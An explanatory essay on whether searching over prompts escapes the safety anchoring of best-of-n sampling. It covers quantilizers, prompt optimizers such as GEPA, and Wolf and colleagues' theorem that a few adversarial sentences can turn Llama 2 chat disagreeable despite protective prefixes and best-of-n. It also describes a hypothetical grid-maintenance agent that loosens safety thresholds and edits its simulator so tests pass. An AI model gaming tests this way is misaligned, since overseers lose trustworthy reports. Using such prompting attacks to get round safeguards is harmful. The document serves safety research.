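# Does searching over prompts free a language model's outputs from the pull of its usual behaviour?

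## What does it mean for a language model to anchor a search?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most users take the first answer they get, but they can also use search, in which the model generates many answers, a second program scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Search improves results on many tasks, but it worries people who work on AI safety because the highest-scoring answer can be something that nobody wanted.

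One reply to the worry is that the model's ordinary behaviour anchors the search and so limits the damage. The model learned from human writing, so most of its outputs resemble what people write, and a search over those outputs chooses mostly from text of that kind. But a model's outputs depend on its input, and a program can search over inputs too. An output that almost never follows one input may routinely follow another. How well this reply holds up depends on how far a change of input can shift the model's outputs, and on what that change requires.

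### From context to output

A model's context is all the text it receives before it starts to generate, and the prompt is the part of the context that someone chooses. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any context it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) has a toy case with three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide each result by the total, which here gives about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. A program that always takes the top token (greedy decoding) will write "a" every time, while one that samples from these probabilities will write "c" about once in thirty tries. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the output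 is complete.

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) treats a language model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. Changing the prompt can therefore change the probability of every response.

Best-of-n is about the simplest search over such a distribution. It draws n outputs independently from the same context, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1, it is ordinary sampling. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict human judgments.

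An output is typical under a context if it is of a kind that has substantial probability there, such as refusals or programs that delete their own tests. The definition uses the probability of the kind because even an ordinary paragraph has a minute probability of its own. To call an output typical or atypical without qualification, one has to fix a reference context, for instance the plain instructions with which a company ships its product. The distribution of outputs under the reference context is the anchor when somebody relies on it to keep the results of a search near ordinary behaviour.

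### Why a search might need one

Scores are proxies for what people want, and they stop being reliable when optimized hard. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Carey (2019) lists some well-known cases in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses the term "Extremal Goodhart" for the general pattern, in which optimizing a proxy hard leads outside the region where the proxy was useful.

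*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more serious hypothetical case. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can forbid each trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand. In the paper's model, causing a catastrophe takes competence, and random or simple behaviour does no great harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that a score used as a stand-in for the true objective can satisfy strong guarantees over every possible state of the world and still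 be catastrophic.

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks compares two ways of making a picture of a cat to show how a model's habits might help. Adjusting a picture until an image classifier's "cat" score is as high as possible produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator, which learned to imitate real pictures, produces a picture of a cat when given the caption "cat". Marks applies the same reasoning to actions. If the people in the training data never knock over vases, a model that imitates them is unlikely to knock over vases either, whatever the score rewards.

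### The argument and its arithmetic

Put as premises, the anchoring argument runs like this:

1. Under the reference context, the outputs that people fear are rare. Together they have some very small probability p.
2. The search draws n outputs under that context and returns one of them.
3. Selection among n draws cannot multiply the probability of any set of outputs by more than n.
4. The number n is far smaller than 1/p.
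5. Therefore the search returns a feared output with probability at most np, which is still small.

The third premise is a theorem with a two-line proof. Let S be any set of outputs, and let p be the probability that a single draw lands in S.

- Best-of-n can return a member of S only if at least one of the n draws lies in S.
- The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np.

Suppose an output has one chance in a billion under the reference context, and the search draws 1,000 samples. The search then returns that output with probability at most one in a million, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else. An even chance of seeing it would require about 700 million draws. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even if an adversary designed the scorer.

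This bound is also close to the best possible. *BOND* (2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-n as the original probability times two factors. The first penalizes outputs that score below many others, and is close to 1 for the highest-scoring outputs. The second equals n when the same output practically never comes up twice. In that case, the highest-scoring outputs become almost n times likelier.

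A second way to measure the shift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one. Since this ratio never exceeds n, the divergence cannot exceed log n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves a tighter bound, log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier work had taken for the exact value. For n = 1,000 this bound is 5.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The true divergence can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely outputs and the score prefers one, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples one draws.

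The logarithm makes best-of-n a weak optimizer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* compares it with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise the score. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n needs around 60,000 samples to get that far. Optimizing over a short distance can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, there is always some imperfect score that an agent can optimize to beat a harmless baseline, provided a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that baseline.

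This does not make best-of-n reliable, because the fourth premise leaves room for ordinary failures. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-n on a small Llama model, using a reward model as the scorer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. Yu and colleagues explain that larger samples contain more atypical responses, which the reward model misjudges. A search that draws 512 samples can easily include an error that occurs once in 500, and the bound np does not rule this out. The anchoring argument therefore protects against outputs that are very rare under the context, but not against flaws that are merely uncommon.

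### Quantilizers

This reasoning predates its use on language models. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it for software agents in general in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and is indifferent to whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution over actions. This distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer.

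A quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution's probability and scales up what remains, so no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. Suppose that actions can do harm that the utility function leaves out. The expected harm is a sum of harms weighted by their probabilities, so if no harm is negative, the sum can grow by a factor of at most 1/q. Choosing from the top tenth therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and choosing from the top hundredth at most a hundred times. Taylor also proved a kind of optimality. As a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* puts it, if all one knows about the harm is that its expected value under the base distribution is bounded, no other strategy has a better guarantee. The same comment recommends best-of-n as a simpler procedure that is almost as good. For best-of-n, q is roughly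 1/n.

Carey shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the proviso about negative costs. If the part of the goal that nobody wrote down can be hugely positive as well as hugely negative, people's average record may look acceptable because a few very good actions offset some terrible ones. Selection may then keep the terrible ones and drop the rest, so the guarantee no longer holds. Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks. They did better than pure optimizers on all three, since the optimizers gamed the score every time. They clearly beat plain imitation only on a task with a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These results give quantilizers modest support and suggest that much of the benefit came from imitation.

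MIRI's announcement adds that everything depends on how one specifies the base distribution. Nobody knows how to write down the distribution of actions that a decent person might take. Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes getting it from a language model by telling the model that it is "a good person" who wants to accomplish some task and letting it describe how. The output will probably be a plan that a good person might write. Sampling once gives a system about as safe and useful as such a person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry.

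Jermyn then changes the prompt to ask for "a good and extremely capable person", and the model delivers work near the top of the human range. Bad outcomes also become more likely. For example, the model might write as a brilliant biologist whose beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Taking the best of many samples has a similar effect and introduces stranger possibilities, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concludes that power and safety trade off against each other, because whatever makes the system more capable moves it away from the outputs there was reason to trust. Selection is also an inefficient way to gain power, since a thousand samples yield only about ten bits of it, equivalent to halving the field ten times. A commenter objects that quantilizers were only supposed to be safer than systems that don't imitate at all, and that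 a training distribution that is unsafe to begin with is a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off.

### The same context on both sides

Jermyn treats drawing more samples and rewording the prompt as two ways of making the same trade-off, but the difference between them matters a great deal for the anchoring argument. When someone draws more samples, a theorem limits how far the outputs can move from the base distribution. No theorem limits the effect of adding "and extremely capable" to the prompt, because that changes the base distribution itself, and the bounds then apply only to movement from the new one.

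The theorems hold the prompt fixed. Beirami and colleagues prove their bound for every n and every prompt, but it compares best-of-n with single samples under the same prompt. Huang and colleagues also fix a prompt before proving their results. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), whose method combines several models, some of which may be unsafe, states its guarantees for the distributions that the models induce "for a fixed prompt". *BOND* drops the context from its notation. This omission is harmless in a theorem about selection, but it can matter when the theorem is used to make a claim about safety. The second premise of the anchoring argument is that the search draws its samples under the reference context, and a search over prompts does not.

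Suppose the earlier output, which has one chance in a billion in the reference context, has a probability of one half under some other prompt. A single draw under that prompt is 500 million times more likely to produce it than a draw in the reference context. Every bound above still holds, because best-of-n with n = 1 involves no selection and so doesn't change the distribution it draws from.

If a search visits m contexts and draws n samples under each, the chance that a feared output turns up anywhere is at most mn times its probability under the worst context visited. This bound can mend the argument only if feared outputs are rare under every context the search might reach. That changes the first premise, which required them to be rare only under the reference context. Anyone can check the original premise, down to some level of rarity, by drawing samples, but no one can sample from every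 context the search might reach.

Marks conceded that novel inputs might lead to novel outputs. As weak evidence against this, Marks noted that the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model GPT-3 still produced normal-looking results when people fed them gibberish. But typing gibberish at random is different from searching for gibberish that produces unusual results. Carey was more pessimistic. In a two-sentence note, *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey granted that one can model GPT-3 as a quantilizer, but with q equal to the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. That likelihood is tiny for most prompts, so the guarantee is very weak. But it still ties what a prompt can do to how improbable the prompt is. So which outputs that are atypical under the reference context become typical under some other context, and how improbable is that context?

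## How do programs search for a better prompt?

Prompt search tries many prompts and judges each by the outputs that follow it, whereas best-of-n keeps one prompt and tries many outputs. Engineers mostly use prompt search to raise scores on ordinary tasks, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. The search doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

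Every method repeats the same loop:

1. Propose a candidate prompt, usually by changing an earlier one.
2. Run the model with that prompt on some examples of the task.
3. Score the outputs.
4. Keep the candidate if it beats its rivals, and start again.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) formalizes the goal as finding the prompt π that maximizes the average of μ(Φ(x; π), m) over the tasks, using at most B rollouts. Here x is a task, m is the information needed to grade it, μ is a score between 0 and 1, and Φ is the system with its weights fixed. A rollout is one run of the system under a candidate prompt. The formula has no term for how far the outputs under π lie from the outputs under the starting prompt, so if a search stays close to those starting outputs, the cause is something other than its objective.

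A careful search also splits its examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that uses failures on a training set to generate new prompts, selects a prompt by its score on a validation set, and tests the selected prompt on a separate test set.

Search methods differ mainly in how they propose candidate prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts, which is too many to try them all.

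### Swapping tokens with the help of a gradient

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method for models that fill in a blank. One of its tasks was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The prompt consists of the review, a few "trigger" tokens and the blank. Certain words in the blank count as a favourable verdict and others as an unfavourable one. The score is the probability that the model assigns to words for the correct verdict. The search starts with that verdict as the chosen output and changes the trigger tokens to make it more likely.

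Before a model does anything else with a token, it converts it into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Software can calculate how much the score would rise if each of those numbers went up slightly. That list of sensitivities is the gradient, g. One step of the search runs as follows:

1. Choose one trigger position. Run the model forward on a batch of reviews, then run the calculation backward to get g at that position.
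2. For every token w in the vocabulary, estimate what a swap would do. Replacing the current token c changes the log of the score by roughly (e_w − e_c) · g, where e_w and e_c are the two embeddings. The part with c is the same for every candidate, so ranking by e_w · g is enough.
3. Take the k tokens with the highest estimates, make each swap for real and run the model.
4. Keep the token that scores best.

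Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and g were (2, −1). A token at (1, 0.5) would score 1.5 and a token at (0.5, −1) would score 2, so the second would rank higher. The third step is needed because a gradient describes very small changes, while swapping a token is a large one. The estimate can be badly wrong, but it produces a shortlist with little computation. Each round takes one forward pass, one backward pass and k further forward passes, and Shin and colleagues set k to 10 or 100. Testing every token in one position would take tens of thousands of passes.

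With a handwritten prompt, the model RoBERTa classified 85.2 percent of the test reviews correctly. The search found the tokens "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to write, and with them the model reached 91.4 percent. Retraining its weights for the task gives 96.7 percent, so the search closed a little over half the gap between the handwritten prompt and retraining.

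The method needs the model's gradients, so in practice it requires access to the weights. It fixes the template and the number of trigger tokens but allows any token in any trigger position, and the score does not reward grammar or sense.

### Prompts that are not text

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) drops the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens. A model computes with embeddings, so it can be given vectors that don't correspond to any token. A soft prompt of length p is a table of p such vectors, each with as many numbers as an ordinary embedding. The program places them before the embedded input, computes the probability of the correct answer, and uses the gradient to adjust every number in the table slightly to raise this probability. It repeats this over many examples, and each step takes one forward and one backward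 pass per example. The program doesn't need to test a shortlist of candidates, because the changes are small and the gradient describes the effect of small changes.

The table can be tiny. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient ways of adapting models, reports that T5-large, a mid-sized model, stopped improving once the table had 20 vectors, which is about 20,000 numbers, or 0.002 percent of the model's size. On small models, soft prompts did worse than retraining, but they caught up at around ten billion weights.

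The trained vectors need not correspond to text, because a vocabulary supplies only tens of thousands of points in a space that has about a thousand dimensions for T5-large. Training stops wherever the score is good, and nothing pulls the vectors towards those points. One can still look up the real token nearest to each vector, and according to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), these tokens form clusters with related meanings. But replacing a vector with its nearest token changes the input and may lose the effect.

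Every hard prompt of length p is also a possible soft prompt, so the best soft prompt of that length scores at least as well as the best hard one on the training examples. The only restriction on the search is the length. Carey's weak guarantee depends on how likely a human is to write the prompt, so it gives no usable number here, since nobody can type a soft prompt. Using one requires inserting vectors directly into the model, which users of a text-only service cannot do.

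### A language model as the editor

Most recent work uses a language model to propose the candidates. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a model criticize a prompt based on its failures and then edit the prompt to address the criticism. They called the criticism a "gradient", though it is written in prose. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much-studied successor of the same name, which is short for Genetic-Pareto.

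In an invented example of one round of GEPA's search, a bicycle shop in Leeds wants a model to read customers' emails and return the appointment date as year, month and day. The starting instruction is "Give the appointment date." GEPA draws a minibatch of three training emails, all sent on Monday 2 March 2026, and runs the model on them.

| Email | Model's output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
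| Could I come in on Thursday? | Thursday | 2026-03-05 |
| Please move me from 04/03 to 06/03. | 2026-04-03 | 2026-03-06 |
| See you on 9 March. | 2026-03-09 | 2026-03-09 |

The score is one out of three. The grader also returns a comment on each output, such as "expected 2026-03-05, but this is not a date". A second language model, the reflection model, receives the instruction, the emails, the outputs and the comments. It diagnoses three faults: the first output repeats a weekday without working out the date, and the second picks the old appointment and reads the month before the day. It then writes a new instruction:

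> Return the appointment date as YYYY-MM-DD. Work out weekdays from the date of the email. Customers write the day before the month. If a customer moves an appointment, return the new date.

GEPA runs the new instruction on the same three emails and would discard it if the score did not rise. The score rises to three, so GEPA tests the instruction on a validation set of, say, four other emails. Suppose the old instruction got the first and fourth of these right. The new one gets the first three right but fails on the fourth, which came from an American who writes the month first.

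A simpler program would now keep only the new instruction. GEPA records which instructions did best on each validation email, and drops one only if another does at least as well on every email and better on at least one. Here it keeps both. The old instruction is best or tied for best on two emails and the new one on three, so GEPA starts the next rewrite from the old one with probability 2/5 and from the new one with probability 3/5. When the budget runs out, it returns the instruction with the highest average score, which for now is the new one.

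Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA with this selection rule raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points, while a version that always developed the current best prompt raised it by 6.1. That version tended to get stuck refining one idea.

The round in the example took ten rollouts and one call to the reflection model. In the real experiments, the minibatch also had three examples, so a rejected proposal took six rollouts. The validation set often had 300 examples, so an accepted proposal often took 306. GEPA therefore uses most of its budget to check prompts and very little to propose them.

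GEPA only needs to send text to the model and read its output, so it works on closed commercial models. It has no explicit rule about which prompts are allowed. The candidates are whatever the reflection model writes when prompted to improve an instruction and include any specialized facts about the task that it can find in the feedback. They are therefore samples from a language model too, and they tend to be fluent and on topic, but they can grow long. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded the instructions from 358 tokens to 1,599 for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools, and the scores rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points.

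### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and adjusts the model's weights to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO always got 24,000 rollouts. The table gives the reported test scores in percent.

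| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
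| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of six tasks, though by less than a point on LiveBench-Math, and lost clearly on AIME. Its largest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to write search queries and the grader's comments list the documents the model failed to find. GEPA can write lessons from those comments into the instruction, while GRPO learns only from the score.

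The result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The main GRPO runs trained a small set of add-on weights, with settings the team chose by hand after trying several values, though a run that trained all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. Agrawal and colleagues also note that recent projects with GRPO typically use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends that readers of such comparisons ask separately how quickly a method finds good behaviour and how wide a range of behaviour it could ever produce. GEPA's results are evidence about speed, not evidence that prompts can produce behaviour that changes to the weights cannot. The 2026 paper also notes later work in which a simpler prompt search, Naive Prompt Optimization, was competitive with GEPA, and GRPO did better on some tasks.

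GEPA has an optional step that merges prompts from two lines of descent, but the step seems dispensable. In the original experiments, merging helped GPT-4.1 mini a little and hurt Qwen3 8B. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) then compared merges with rewrites on five tasks and two models, and the average rewrite did better every time.

### What later tests found

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer models that reason at length before answering. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2 to 90.8 percent and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8 to 90.4. It produced no gain on HotpotQA, where DeepSeek's score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points and the search for Qwen returned the one-line starting prompt. The HotpotQA result doesn't flatly contradict the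 2025 one, because Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant paragraphs, while the earlier system had to find them.

The winning prompt for DeepSeek on MATH-500 told the model to output only the boxed answer, to prefer exact values to decimals, and to write multiple-choice letters the way the grader expected. The search tried six prompts, including the first. The bound on best-of-n does not cover a choice among prompts, so the small number of candidates is not in itself a reason to expect a small shift in the model's outputs.

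Prompt search is also a kind of best-of-n, since it keeps the highest scorer among k candidates, and part of that score is luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the luck as (σ/√n) · √(2 ln k), where n is the number of validation examples and σ measures how much the difference between two prompts varies from one example to the next. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with 100 examples, nine candidates and σ = 0.181, this comes to 3.8 points. The winner led by 1.3 points on the validation set, and that lead vanished on the test set. On MATH-500 the lead was 6.0 points against an estimate of 3.4, and the gain was real. With a rival method, SkillOpt, a 15.6-point gain on the validation set became a 3.2-point loss on the test set.

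Results also vary from model to model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimizers on eight models, using chess puzzles with known solutions. Four of the models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. GEPA raised the average score of six models, mostly by a point or two. No optimizer improved GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two strongest models they tried to optimize. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but that model's best prompt made five of the other seven worse. Agrawal and colleagues had seen better transfer, with prompts that GEPA found using Qwen3 8B raising GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points. Some optimized prompts evidently contain information about the task that helps other models too, while others suit only the way one model usually behaves.

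A search that starts from a bad prompt can fail completely. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective first prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.8 to 13.5 percent. Too little data is another obstacle. *MAGE* (2026) found that well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimizer of this type when there were 30 training examples.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed about 20,000 comparisons between a prompt and its revision. Of 60 associations between a type of edit and a type of task, only two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both involved sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words. On these tasks, edits that prompted the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about 6 points, and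 edits that added redundant material were associated with a loss of about the same size. These correlations don't establish that the edits caused the changes, because optimizers tend to make particular edits after particular failures.

The most negative results come from Yang and Li's *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026). They tested four families of optimizer, including GEPA, on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash and found no significant gain from any. Many of the tests used only 20 held-out examples, so a modest improvement could have been missed. Their explanation is that a prompt can correct a misunderstanding about the format or the instructions but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. When Yang and Li cut outputs off at 150 tokens, every optimizer failed, as one would expect. GEPA did improve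 the score of another model, gpt-6, on a financial task, partly by inferring the rubric from the grader's comments.

This explanation fits the gains on MATH-500, many of which came from conventions about how to write an answer. In the failed searches, no prompt tried made the model more accurate, often on tasks where it was already close to its best. This is not evidence that prompts have little effect on a model's outputs, because a prompt that made the same model answer in verse, or refuse to answer, would change almost every output and still count as a failed candidate in these experiments.

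## How can a prompt make a rare behaviour the likely one?

A language model learns from text by many authors. Two people can begin a sentence with the same words and finish it differently, so a model that predicts text well has to use the preceding words as evidence about who is writing. A prompt can make a rare behaviour likely by supplying evidence for the kind of author who behaves that way.

To make this exact, one treats the model as a mixture. Each component k is a source, author or task with its own distribution Pₖ over text, and it has a weight wₖ before the model receives any context. After a context x, the probability of an output y is

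P(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · Pₖ(y | x), where wₖ(x) = wₖ Pₖ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(x).

The second equation is Bayes' rule, and the new weights wₖ(x) are the posterior. A component gains weight if it gives the context a higher probability than the other components do on average. Nobody programs this rule into a language model, but training favours a model that gives high probability to the text that comes next. If that text comes from a mixture, no predictions do better on average than those from Bayes' rule. A network can approximate these predictions without storing a list of components.

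### Two coins

Suppose a predictor has learned from sequences of coin flips. In 999 of every 1,000 sequences, the coin lands heads 20 percent of the time, and in the remaining one it lands heads 70 percent of the time. The 70 percent coin therefore starts with a weight of 0.001. Each head in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 percent coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

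| Prompt | Weight on the 70 percent coin | Chance that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 20% |
| Five heads | 34% | 37% |
| Ten heads | 99.6% | 70% |
| Seven heads and three tails | 25% | 33% |

With the empty prompt as the reference context, the feared output of ten heads in a row has a chance of about 1 in 35,000. After a prompt of ten heads, the chance of ten more is about 1 in 36. Best-of-n would need about 1,000 samples under the empty prompt to match a single sample under the new one. The increase cannot be much larger in this example, because a component that starts at 0.001 can gain at most a thousandfold. The new prompt also has a chance of only about 1 in 35,000, which fits Carey's remark that the quantilizer guarantee weakens as the prompt becomes less likely.

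### The best prompt need not look like the output

In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained more than a thousand small networks on coin flips and other binary sequences, then tried every possible prompt up to a maximum length. In one setting, half the training sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The aim was to make the network predict the 70 percent coin as accurately as possible. The best prompt was all heads, at the maximum length. Each head is evidence for the 70 percent coin and each tail is evidence for the other, so ten heads work much better than seven heads and three tails, even though the 70 percent coin typically produces the mixed sequence.

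The best prompt depends on the whole training mixture. If training includes coins of every bias equally often, the best long prompt for a 70 percent coin has about 70 percent heads. If training includes only 20 and 70 percent coins, and the aim is to predict one flip of a 60 percent coin with a prompt of at most ten flips, the best prompt has five heads and five tails. This prompt puts about 80 percent of the weight on the 70 percent coin, so the predicted probability of heads is 59.8 percent.

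Wenliang and colleagues found a similar pattern with skill. They trained networks on the records of simulated players who chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Some players chose at random, some used a near-optimal strategy, and others fell in between. The prompt was a record of eight choices and their results, and the network then played 300 rounds. The prompts that led the network to earn the most showed a player who explored little and stuck to the machine that paid. An expert's record had to be four times as long to produce the same earnings. If language models behave similarly, a safety test that tries only natural examples of a behaviour will underestimate how common a searched prompt could make it.

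But luck in the test examples makes it hard to find the best prompt. For the mixture of two coins, with prompts of up to five flips, Wenliang and colleagues derive a 65 percent chance that the search picks five heads when the test data are ten single flips, 55 percent with a hundred and 68 percent with 10,000. With ten or a hundred test flips, the search picks five heads only if at least 70 percent of them are heads. That happens more often with ten flips because getting exactly seven heads is common.

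This does little to keep the model to its usual behaviour. Five heads give a prediction of 69.9 percent and four give 69.7 percent, so a search can miss the best prompt and still bring out the rare behaviour. Wenliang and colleagues found many prompts in this setting that did almost as well as the best one.

They also tried real language models, where nobody can search all possible text or know the true mixture behind it. They further trained GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on film reviews and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write candidate prompts. They scored each prompt by how well it helped the models predict positive or negative reviews. The best prompts averaged about three words. Gemma-3's were mostly predictable, such as "An easy 10 out of 10." For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both negative and positive reviews. The search needed between 1,000 and 2,000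 reviews for an even chance of identifying the best candidate, while prompt optimizers typically use about 200 examples. These results resemble those of the coin experiments, but they don't show that the language models were reweighting components.

### A theorem about bad components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions a prompt that brings out a bad behaviour always exists. They write the model's distribution over text as

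P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is everything else, and α is the weight on P₋ before any prompt. A function scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The theorem has two conditions:

- After any prompt at all, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, where γ is a negative number.
- After any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the expected KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ on the next sentence is greater than β, where β is a positive number. Wolf and colleagues call this distinguishability.

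Then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε.

The proof draws the prompt from P₋. Each sentence raises the log-odds of P₋ by more than β on average. The odds start at about α, so it takes roughly (log 1/α)/β sentences to make them even. The remaining terms cover the extra text needed to come within ε of γ. The prompt's length depends on α only through its logarithm, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences.

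The predictor with weights of 0.999 and 0.001 meets these conditions if each flip counts as a sentence and heads are bad. The 70 percent coin then has an expected score of −0.4, and β is about 0.58. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 18 flips, but eight heads are enough. The formula gives a larger number because the theorem relies on prompts that are typical output of the bad component, and all-heads prompts are more effective.

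Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a model that Meta trained to be a well-behaved assistant. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used it in place of P₋, with the original model as P₊. They estimated β at about 20 nats per sentence. They then prompted the original with sentences generated by the disagreeable copy, and the original became disagreeable after about three sentences. The model's default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

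Estimates of log 1/α for the tested behaviours range from 18 to 30. Taken literally, they give the bad component a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Ordinary sampling would almost never reveal it, yet a prompt of a few sentences is enough to bring it out. The estimates are rough because the copy is not a true component, and disagreeableness is a mild fault compared with the outputs people fear most.

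The theorem extends to some common defences. Suppose a developer places a protective prefix of s sentences before the user's text. Under some further assumptions about how similar the components are, the attack length guaranteed to work grows by about (β′/β)s plus a term proportional to √s, where β′ is an upper limit on the divergence per sentence. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies enter the context and count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to outweigh them too.

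The third defence is best-of-n, in which a scorer picks the best-behaved of n responses. One good response among the n defeats the attack, so the prompt must make P₊ about n times less likely than before, which takes log n more nats of evidence. At β nats per sentence, this lengthens the guaranteed attack by only (log n)/β sentences. If β is 20, drawing 1,000 samples adds about a third of a sentence.

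### What the theorem needs

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the equation for P assumes very little. The stronger assumptions are about the components. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a certain dangerous sentence whichever author it imitates. No component favours the sentence, so using a prompt to reweight the components leaves it as rare as before. The abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the proof needs a component that keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt. A fixed persona or a consistent political slant fits this description better than an isolated mistake does.

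The second condition can also fail. If additional sentences from P₋ carry less and less evidence, the required prompt length no longer grows with the logarithm of 1/α and may be much greater. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on context length could then work as a safeguard.

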